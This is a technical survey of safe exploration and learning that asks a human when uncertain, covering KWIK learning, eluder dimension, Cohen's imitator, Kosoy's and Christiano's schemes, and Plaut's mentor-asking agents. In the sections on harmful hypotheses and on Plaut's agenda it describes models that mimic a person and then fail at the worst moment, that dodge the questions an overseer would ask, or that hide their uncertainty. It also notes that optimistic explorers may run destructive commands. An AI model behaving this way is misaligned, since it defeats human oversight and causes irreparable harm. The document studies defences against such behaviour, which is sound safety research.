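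The slowdown that Szita and Szepesvári found in the agnostic model can be large even for simple problems, such as learning linear functions. In a realizable problem with exact labels and 2,000 weights, the learner abstains at most 2,000 times. In the agnostic version, the target only has to be within D = 0.2 of some linear function.

1. In 2,000 dimensions, there are at least 480 million vectors of length 1 whose pairwise products are all between −0.2 and 0.2. A random choice of signs for the coordinates produces such a set with positive probability.
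2. The adversary presents these vectors one at a time and labels each 0.
3. When a new vector v arrives, all labels so far fit the zero function. They also fit the function v·x to within 0.2, because v is nearly perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. That function equals 1 on v itself.
4. The true value at v may therefore be 0 or 1. A learner whose answers must be within 0.45 of the truth has to abstain on every vector.

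A small systematic error thus removes the main advantage of linear functions, which is that the answers to some inputs determine the answers to others. To preserve this advantage, the approximation error has to be very small. In *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2020) found the critical size for a related problem, in which the program approximates the value of each action directly instead of learning a model of the environment. Let ρ be the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and d the eluder dimension of the class. If the approximation error is at most of order ρ/√d, the program can find the optimal policy after a number of attempts proportional to d.

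Together with an earlier lower bound, this result shows that the condition is also necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that needs only polynomially many attempts. With ρ = 0.5, the approximation error must be at most about 0.05 when d = 100 and about 0.005 when d = 10,000. A richer class usually has a smaller approximation error, but its larger eluder dimension makes the condition stricter.

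Ross and Bagnell (2012) showed in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that any online learning algorithm whose average regret tends to zero can lead to a nearly optimal policy, provided that some model in the class has a low training error. The algorithm doesn't have to identify which of its predictions are accurate, but it does need a good exploration distribution, a source of data that covers the states that matter. Recordings of a skilled driver might provide one. This approach avoids the difficulty of agnostic KWIK learning by assuming that somebody has already solved much of the exploration problem.

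### Exploration theory since KWIK

Most later theory keeps the optimism of Rmax but drops the strict division into known and unknown. Instead, the program adds to each estimate a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, as the Yahoo method does. This greatly reduces exploration of clearly bad actions. Suppose one action is known to have an average reward of 0.9 and an untried one has a true average of 0.1. With ε = δ = 0.05, a KWIK learner abstains on the untried action 738 times before it gives an estimate. A program that uses margins can typically reject the action after three tries, because by then even an optimistic estimate is below 0.9.

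These algorithms usually give up the finite limit on exploration. To stay reliable over longer runs, many of them slowly increase their margins with time, so they occasionally retry actions that looked bad. Their guarantees bound the regret, which may grow forever but more slowly than the number of steps, T. For linear bandits, the average regret falls roughly as 1/√T, whereas the general reduction from KWIK learning gives 1/T^(1/3) when the KWIK bound is of order 1/ε².

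Other algorithms avoid learning a full model. Delayed Q-learning, from 2006, estimates only the value of each state-action pair, not where it leads. Its bound on failures grows with S instead of S², although it depends more strongly on ε. Avoiding a full model matters even more when the program receives camera images or other rich observations, since predicting every detail of the next image would be infeasible. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) studied environments in which such observations come from a small number of hidden states. Their algorithm explores systematically while using a function class to approximate future performance, and they proved a bound on how much experience it needs.

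KWIK learning is no longer the main framework for exploration theory, but researchers still use its central counting argument in the form of the eluder dimension. They were still proving new bounds on that dimension in 2026.

### When trying an unknown action is unsafe

When KWIK-Rmax abstains on an action, the program treats that action as the best one possible and tries it as soon as the assumed reward justifies the effort, rather than stopping or calling for help. If one of a million commands destroys a database, the program may well run it to learn its effect.

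The bound on failures doesn't rule this out, because it compares the program with the best policy from its current state. If a robot drives off a cliff and can never move again, every policy has the same value from then on, so the robot's behavior counts as optimal. The LEGO robot could recover from leaving its area because the experiment put it back at the start, but outside the laboratory there is often nobody who can undo the error.

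If the program instead treated unknown actions as the worst possible, it would avoid the cliff, but it would also avoid every untried action that might be useful, like the learner that never touched the switches. To explore safely where errors are permanent, the program needs a way to learn about an action without taking it, for instance from a mentor who already knows what the action does.

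## Predicting a human's judgments and asking when hypotheses disagree

A program doesn't have to try a dangerous action if it can predict what a person would say about it. It could run commands it predicts its overseer would approve, and ask when it can't predict the answer. KWIK learning fits this arrangement closely because the target is the overseer's judgment, each abstention is a question to the overseer, and the KWIK bound limits the number of questions.

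### Inductive ambiguity identification

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes eight research problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. One of them, inductive ambiguity identification, is to build a system that detects when its past examples don't settle how to classify a new case, and asks the user only then. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as "no significant mistakes after a certain period", because in some settings a single error could be catastrophic.

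They illustrate the problem with an old parable in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness instead. A KWIK learner whose hypothesis class contains both a tank-type rule and a brightness rule would abstain on the first sunny photograph of an American tank. The label would then eliminate the brightness rule.

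Other methods offered weaker guarantees. A Bayesian classifier becomes unsure about the sunny American tank only if it has a variable for the light, and choosing the right variables is hard. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one about, say, 95% of the time, which still allows many errors. Most active-learning methods assume that future inputs resemble past ones, which would be false if the Soviets started disguising their tanks once the classifier was in use. KWIK learning allows inputs to change in response to the learner.

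Jessica Taylor also explained the idea in a talk, which has a written version from 2017, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The example is a classifier for points in a plane that has seen four positive and four negative points. Taylor draws four models that all fit these points. The models disagree about a new point, so the classifier asks a human for the label and updates which models it considers plausible. In the full version, the learner must state the probability that a human would give the label 1, and each human answer is a single random sample from that distribution.

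The problem is harder than the drawing suggests, because a classifier whose boundary can be any straight line has no finite KWIK bound. KWIK learning can handle linear classes only when the probability itself is a weighted sum of the inputs.

A finite class is simpler. Suppose 100 experts predict how a human would answer each question, and one of them is always accurate. If the human's answers never vary and the experts give yes/no predictions, enumeration needs at most 99 questions. If the answers vary and the experts give probabilities, the bound for choosing between forecasters applies, which is about 76,000 questions for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

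### Two objections and a weaker assumption

Taylor raised two objections to using KWIK learning this way. First, the true rule has to be in the hypothesis class, but the world is too large for the learner to represent in full. Second, the known algorithms cover only very simple classes. Taylor and colleagues added that agnostic KWIK learning, which relaxes the requirement that the class contain the true rule, can need exponentially many labels even for linear functions. They suggested extending the framework to neural networks, but expected this to require different statistical assumptions. A single ReLU neuron has an exponentially large eluder dimension, which supports that expectation.

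They also suggested representing ambiguity without a list of candidate rules. A system could have a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, and it might be enough for this distribution to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others. Taylor's talk makes this precise. Let Q be the system's prior over rules, and let P be the unknown distribution from which the true rule really comes. The assumption is that, for every rule f,

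Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

In other words, P makes up at least 1/k of Q. The system isn't told which part of Q is P, but it should perform almost as well as if it were.

Any event with probability q under Q therefore has probability at most kq under P. If k = 100 and the system calculates a 1 in 10 million chance that an answer is disastrous, the true chance is at most 1 in 100,000. The same factor applies to expected counts, so if the system calculates that it will ask 50 questions on average, the true average is at most 5,000.

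If P spreads its weight over many rules, the assumption no longer requires Q to give any single rule much weight. But a KWIK guarantee has to hold for whichever target an adversary picks. P then puts all its weight on that target, so Q must give every possible target a weight of at least 1/k, which again limits the guarantee to a finite class.

Taylor reported only initial results, which suggested that a system could do well and avoid catastrophes in some cases, such as online supervised learning. The follow-up work named in the talk moved away from abstention. *Online Learning 1* develops Taylor's idea of having each expert propose a correction to the learner's prediction. The learner picks the prediction that the weighted experts would together leave unchanged, which limits its regret compared with following any one expert's corrections. But the learner predicts in every round and then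 learns how each correction would have done, so the result doesn't bound the number of questions. The next post, *online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes*, aims for a chosen trade-off between reward and catastrophes rather than zero catastrophes.

### Hypotheses that fail at the worst moment

A large hypothesis class may contain rules whose errors are especially harmful. For example, the class of all programs up to a certain length includes some that match a person's answers for years and then give a wrong answer where it does the most damage.

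Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how to find such rules in time. In an example from *Active learning for opaque predictors*, a predictor gives half its weight to the intended model and half to a harmful one that differs from it only in a few strategically chosen situations. A label from any one of those situations eliminates the harmful model. The difficulty is getting that label before the system acts on a harmful prediction.

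*Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, while a human has time to answer only one. The day goes well only if all the predictions are acceptable. If the two models disagree on one question that day, a random check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. A system that can compare the models can send the human that question.

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers n predictors, of which one is good and the rest may be harmful in any way. Christiano proposed looking for questions on which they disagree and asking the human those questions. If the human's answers never vary and the good predictor is always right, this is the enumeration algorithm. An opaque predictor makes disagreements harder to find because it outputs only its combined prediction, not the hypotheses behind it.

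### An imitator that asks the person it imitates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and defers to them when it is unsure. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the effects of any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. The demonstrator may act randomly, and both the demonstrator and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. The demonstrator's policy only has to belong to a known finite or countably infinite set of models, each with positive prior weight. At each step, the imitator does the following.

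1. It ranks the models by their current weight, which is the prior weight updated on the demonstrator's past choices. Its own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It keeps the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives that action, and takes the action with that probability.
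4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

α sets how cautious the imitator is. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 0.1, the model at 0.09 would need a weight of 0.099, so only the two heaviest qualify. With α = 0.05, that model also qualifies. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the true one more likely to be among them but also leads to more questions.

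Suppose one top model assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator approving a request, and another assigns 0.5. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 0.5 for approving and 0.3 for rejecting, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability, 0.2. If one model assigns probability 1 to approval and the other assigns probability 1 to rejection, the imitator always asks.

As long as the true model is among the top models, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The probability that it takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take is therefore zero. Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. That bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so it gives little protection against events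 that are merely rare.

### How often the imitator asks

Let θₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, let w be the prior weight of the true model, and let A be the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θₜ³ over an infinite run is at most

S = A(24/w + 12)/α³

The cube appears because θₜ is both the measure of disagreement between the top models and the probability that the imitator asks. A result on Bayesian prediction limits the total squared disagreement on the choices that the imitator observes, and it observes a choice only when it asks. The squared disagreement θₜ² is therefore multiplied by θₜ, which gives θₜ³.

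The theorem implies that the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3). That number can grow without limit even when the sum of cubes is finite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of questions would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and would keep growing. The imitator therefore has a sublinear bound on its expected number of questions but no KWIK bound.

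The probability that the true model ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, so α has to be well below w. With two actions, w = 0.01, and α = 0.001, that probability is at most 10%, and S is about 4.8 trillion. The bound on questions is therefore uninformative for the first 4.8 trillion steps, because it exceeds one question per step. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers the limit on that probability to 1% but makes S a thousand times larger.

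In practice the imitator may ask far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the employee sets each one to "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities.

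With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked on about 4% of those steps. The theoretical bound doesn't become informative in this example until about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The simulated employee was much easier to learn than a real person, because it was one of the models and the features were independent of one another.

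A KWIK learner with a finite set of models could stop asking altogether, because its predictions only have to be accurate to within a fixed ε. This accuracy can be insufficient for an imitator. If the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the learner gives it a probability of 0.01, an imitator that samples from this prediction takes the action about once in a hundred steps. Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this by continuing to ask so that its errors shrink toward zero, but this takes an unlimited number of questions.

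They say the main weaknesses of their approach are that the model class must contain the true model and that α must be chosen. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and they have no general method for estimating it. Since α must be smaller than w, S grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

### Asking only when harmful hypotheses could decide the answer

Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the discussion, Christiano argued that any such method may have to ask about 1/w questions, even if the human's answers never vary. Suppose there are N equally weighted models and N decisions, and on each decision one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the lone model is wrong, but on one unknown decision it is the true model, and all the others recommend a catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision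 that is, so it has to ask every time. Cohen agreed. Christiano thought the true model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

In this example, harmful models have nearly all the weight. Vanessa Kosoy replied with a scheme for the case where they have only a small part of it. She assumed that the questions are yes/no and that each hypothesis predicts a definite answer. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w, and the learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. Harmful hypotheses have a combined weight of at most b. The learner is given both w and b.

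For each question, the learner adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict "yes" and of those that predict "no".

- If all of them predict the same answer, it gives that answer.
- If one side is heavier by more than b, it gives that side's answer.
- Otherwise it asks the human and removes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

With b = 0.1, the learner answers "yes" when the weight splits 0.62 for "yes" and 0.38 for "no". Even if harmful hypotheses supplied 0.1 of the weight for "yes", the others would still favor it by 0.52 to 0.38. When the split is 0.53 to 0.47, harmful hypotheses could have put "yes" ahead, so the learner asks.

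We can derive the number of questions in two steps. Let W be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses. At the start, W is at most 1.

1. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most b, so the heavier side weighs at most (W + b)/2. Whatever the human answers, the remaining weight is at most that. The amount by which W exceeds b therefore falls by at least half with each question, and after log₂(1/b) questions, rounded up, W is at most 2b.
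2. From then on, each question still removes at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least w. The true hypothesis always stays, so the learner asks at most 2b/w − 1 more questions.

The total is at most log₂(1/b) + 2b/w, apart from rounding. It depends mainly on b/w, the ratio of the harmful weight to the truth's weight, and very little on the number of harmless hypotheses. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, w is one in a million, and the bounds are as follows.

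| Harmful hypotheses, at most | b | Bound on questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 213 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,009 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 200,003 |
| Any number | 1 | 999,999 |

The last row is enumeration, because no lead is ever large enough when b = 1. When b is small, the learner can ask far fewer than |H| − 1 questions, because it may give a wrong answer as long as the harmless hypotheses would have chosen that answer too.

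The learner sees no label after answering, so it can repeat such an error forever. If it saw a label every round, it would make at most log₂(1/w) errors, like a learner that follows the majority.

Whether these errors are harmless depends on another of Kosoy's assumptions, that a predictor is safe if it uses only harmless hypotheses. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. The assumption can fail even when no hypothesis is malicious. If each of a million hypotheses predicts that a different command is the one that would destroy a database, nearly all of them predict that any given command is safe, so the learner approves even the destructive one.

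### What Christiano accepted and what he left open

Christiano agreed that the scheme settles the number of questions for Bayesian predictors when the human's answers never vary. If the answers vary, harmful hypotheses could shift the probabilities slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. In that case, he expected the number of questions to be on the order of (b/w)², so a ratio of 1,000 would mean about a million questions. Cohen was less sure that the result extends so easily, because probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum, as with his own imitator.

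The biggest open question was the size of b/w. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would allow over 10³⁰ questions. He argued that if a model of a human takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. Under a prior that halves the weight with each extra bit, that difference alone gives the harmful model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one.

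Cohen expected the opposite, because a harmful model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. The part that works out the right answer should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it.

Cohen also pointed out that the number of questions depends on more than weight. If a single harmful model is n times as heavy as the truth, one well-timed question eliminates it. The bound of 2b/w is close to the actual number of questions only if the harmful weight is spread over many models that fail at different times. Cohen argued, without a proof, that such models would tend to fail at the same few important moments, so each question would eliminate many of them. Christiano objected, also without a proof, that a capable harmful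 model would avoid moments when the learner is likely to ask.

Kosoy first argued that the ratio should be manageable but later withdrew the argument. She then proposed a different prior that would remove one advantage of harmful hypotheses. Christiano worried that any remaining flaw in the prior could favor them.

The scheme also has to track many hypotheses at once. Christiano thought training a neural network is more like searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms probably run only one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to detect every dangerous disagreement could multiply the computation required by b/w.

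Kosoy also assumed that asking is always safe. Christiano wondered whether many systems might stop to ask at the same time, leaving nobody to act when action was urgent. A finite bound on the total number of questions doesn't prevent this.

All these schemes need a prior that gives the truth enough weight, and nobody in the discussion knew how to guarantee one for a real person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) limits the number of questions to a mentor without relying on such a prior.

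## Asking a mentor when some errors cannot be undone

Plaut and colleagues replace the prior that Bayesian help-seeking agents need with the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation. The agent makes some small errors and never completely stops asking, so its guarantee is weaker than a KWIK bound, but it can learn many rules that no KWIK learner can.

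### The chance of surviving a whole run

At each step the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical error.

The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. If every payoff is 0.999999, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. A low average error, the usual goal in online learning, is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's, and they want it to tend to zero as the number of steps T grows. If the mentor's own policy has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, an agent with zero regret also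 has a 2% chance.

The agent never observes payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

### Local generalization

Suppose a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. Copying the doctor's earlier decision should be almost as safe as asking again. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

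|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y on that input. The left side is the difference in payoff when the agent faces x but copies the mentor's action for x′. If L is 0.01 per millimeter, copying the decision for the 3 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

The mentor may well act differently in the two situations. The assumption only limits the harm from copying the wrong decision. A wrong action close to a familiar case therefore does little damage, so this agent, unlike a KWIK learner, can make some mistakes.

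If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, size in millimeters would be a poor measure of similarity, and a suitable measure would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how such a measure works, but it must be able to find the distance from a new input to the inputs it has already asked about.

Without this assumption, an agent can cause a catastrophe even when the mentor follows a simple rule. Suppose any departure from the mentor's action is catastrophic, and the mentor answers "yes" only inside one short, hidden interval. If the inputs are uniformly random, an agent that makes a sublinear number of queries will probably not have asked about that interval before it has to act there. Plaut and colleagues show that its worst-case regret tends to 1.

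### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent may have to keep asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's number of queries grows sublinearly with the length of the run, its worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is always safe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the agent knows in advance.

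For a million steps and L = 1, the construction could look like this.

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into 10,000 equal sections. For each section, toss a coin to decide which of two actions is safe there.
2. Give the safe action a payoff of 1. Let the other action's payoff fall from 1 at the edges of the section to 1 − 1/20,000 in the middle, the lowest value that local generalization allows.
3. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the next.

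An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions in those sections, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or less than 1 in 70,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, wrong actions would do so little harm that an agent could be wrong at every step and still survive with a probability of at least 61%. The construction needs more sections as the run gets longer, so the class of possible mentor policies has infinite VC dimension. Positive results therefore need a limit on the policy class.

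### A single cut-off

Suppose the mentor takes one action for inputs up to an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 and another for inputs beyond it. Such thresholds on a continuous line have no finite KWIK bound, but Plaut and colleagues give a simple algorithm that keeps the regret low even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

1. Divide the line into buckets of length 1/g, where g is a number fixed in advance.
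2. Ask about the first input in each bucket, and copy the answer for later inputs in the same bucket.
3. After a bucket has served T/g steps, split it in half. Ask again in the half that doesn't contain the earlier question.

Errors can occur only in the bucket that contains the cut-off. Each error causes a loss of at most L times the bucket's length, so the original bucket contributes a loss of at most LT/g² before it splits. This bound at least halves with each split, so the total loss is at most 2LT/g². The agent asks at most once per bucket, and at most 5g buckets ever exist.

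With L = 1, a million steps and g = 20,000, the agent asks at most 100,000 questions, and its regret is at most 0.005. For the same regret bound over a billion steps, it needs at most 3.2 million questions. The maximum share of steps on which it asks falls from 10% to 0.3%, but the maximum number of questions grows as the square root of the number of steps.

No agent can keep the risk low in this problem with a finite number of questions. The adversary picks an input in the gap around the cut-off and repeats it. Whenever the agent asks, the adversary moves to a new input in the remaining gap. Once the agent has used up its questions, it has to guess. If the guess is wrong, every repetition carries the same small risk, and in a long enough run a catastrophe is nearly certain.

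### The general algorithm

Plaut and colleagues' main algorithm works whenever the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that meets one of two conditions.

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. An adversary may then choose every input.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The adversary then chooses only a distribution for each input, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share of the space. With σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the space receives the next input with a probability of at most 10%.

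For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It replaces the policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
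4. It searches its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is more than a distance r away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
5. If the case is within r, it takes the proposed action.

The weighting in steps 2 and 3 is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method. It keeps the number of wrong actions low. The distance check limits the extra risk from each wrong action to Lr. The regret is at most the sum of these extra risks.

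For one-dimensional inputs, L = 1 and a run of a million steps, the proof sets p to 0.1 and r to 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent takes about 100 wrong actions, for a regret of about 0.01, and asks about 100,000 questions. For n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero as T grows. The agent has to know T, because a longer run requires a stricter distance check from the start.

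### Compared with a KWIK bound

| | KWIK learning | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| When the learner gets feedback | Only after abstaining | Only after asking |
| Number of questions | Finite | Sublinear, without a finite limit |
| Wrong yes/no answers | None, with probability 1 − δ | Some, each close to a familiar case |
| Yes/no classes it can learn | Finite ones | Finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with spread-out inputs |
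| Needs a measure of similarity | No | Yes |

If the mentor follows one of 300 known policies, enumeration is the better method because the learner asks at most 299 questions and takes no wrong actions. The mentor model is useful for infinite classes such as intervals and linear classifiers.

### Environments that never reset

In the model so far, the inputs on which the agent is compared don't depend on its actions. But a robot's actions change its later situation, sometimes permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the agent.

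They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without a mentor can only guess which is which. Their definition of regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under this definition, a robot that has driven off a cliff keeps accumulating regret, whereas the measure used for KWIK-Rmax stops penalizing it.

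The proof connects a standard online learner to this setting in three steps.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action at every step and makes at most d mistakes. If it asks at only k random steps out of T, it makes at most d mistakes on those steps, and therefore about dT/k in the whole run.
2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Add the distance check. Each mistake now adds at most Lr to the risk, and the check requires on the order of 1/rⁿ further questions.
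3. **From little danger to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. A wrong action in a nearly familiar state only slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. If R bounds the sum of these changes, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states stays within R of the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's position costs it at most R per step, and its wrong actions cost at most R in total. The regret is at most (T + 1)R.

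This third step assumes local generalization for the environment's transitions. It works because the agent never observes payoffs, so the earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function at once, including those that represent transition probabilities.

Under the same two conditions on the policy class, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss per step and the rate of asking tend to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's for a Bayesian agent, required a finite number of states. An agent could eventually ask about every state there, but a robot in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice.

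The rates deteriorate quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent needs familiar cases throughout the space.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the rate falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor at more than half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting examples beforehand could reduce these numbers considerably.

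### Declining to act when there is no mentor

Mentors may be unavailable, or there may be too few for the number of agents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, studies an agent that can't ask anyone. For each input, the agent either does nothing, which always earns 0, or follows a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

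Feedback works in the opposite way from KWIK learning, since the agent sees a noisy reward when it acts and learns nothing when it abstains. Inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an input's distance from a central point measures how unfamiliar it is. The policy's reward is positive at the center and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Liaw and Plaut first show that reckless exploration can lead to infinite expected regret. This happens to an agent that always acts on its first input if the policy earns 1 − L‖x‖ and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Caution isn't always enough either. If all inputs in a run of T steps lie at distance T, following the policy might earn 1 every time or lose about LT at once. The agent can't find out which without risking the loss, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in this case.

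Their algorithm abstains on every input farther than ln T from the center. It divides the region inside this limit into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there loses reward. Within the trusted region, it is therefore as optimistic as the exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning. Its regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where the last term covers opportunities missed far from the center. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution.

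Liaw and Plaut simulated runs of up to 500,000 steps with one-dimensional inputs, comparing their cautious algorithm with a standard one that explores without regard to distance. When the policy earned 1 − |x| and inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the standard algorithm had enormous losses, while theirs learned where to act. When inputs came from a normal distribution, extreme values were so rare that the standard algorithm also did well.

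This result doesn't limit the number of abstentions. In the Cauchy simulation, half of all inputs lie where acting loses reward, so even a perfect agent must keep abstaining on half of them. The trusted region grows with the length of the run. At 500,000 steps its radius is about 13, and the agent may accept a loss of about 12 on a single input to learn what happens there. That loss is small compared with the total reward available in the run, but the algorithm wouldn't protect an agent that a loss of 5 would destroy. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in this absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss.

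### A fixed mentor and a known class

The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. If two doctors on different shifts disagree about the same X-ray, no policy can match both unless the input includes who is on duty. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. An agent that sorts X-rays can wait for an answer, but a car on a highway may not be able to wait safely.

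Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, accepts that asking becomes impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. It responds that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. It also considers uncooperative agents, which might hide their uncertainty to avoid asking. Plaut intends the method as part of training agents to be cooperative, not to catch uncooperative ones.

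The agent also needs to know a class that contains the mentor's policy. Even then, the algorithm may take far too long to run, because the finite set of policies that stands in for the class can be huge. For a Littlestone dimension of 5 and a million steps, the bound on the set's size is about 5 × 10²⁸. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Does distance track danger?

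The weakest assumption may be that the agent can measure similarity in a way that reflects danger. Two computer commands can differ by a single space, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes the whole disk. Under a measure based on spelling, they would be nearly identical. Local generalization could still formally hold with a very large L, but the bounds would then be useless. In the example with a single cut-off, L = 1,000 would raise the limit on questions over a million steps from 100,000 to more than three million.

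*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent notices when a situation has changed in a way that matters. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor.

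Asking whenever the agent was unsure of its next move improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin. Deciding when to ask with anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an observation is, worked somewhat better. Asking at random moments beat the methods based on the agent's uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detectors.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The program that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation of the game, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's representation apparently didn't include the coin, so distances measured in it couldn't have revealed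 that the coin had moved.

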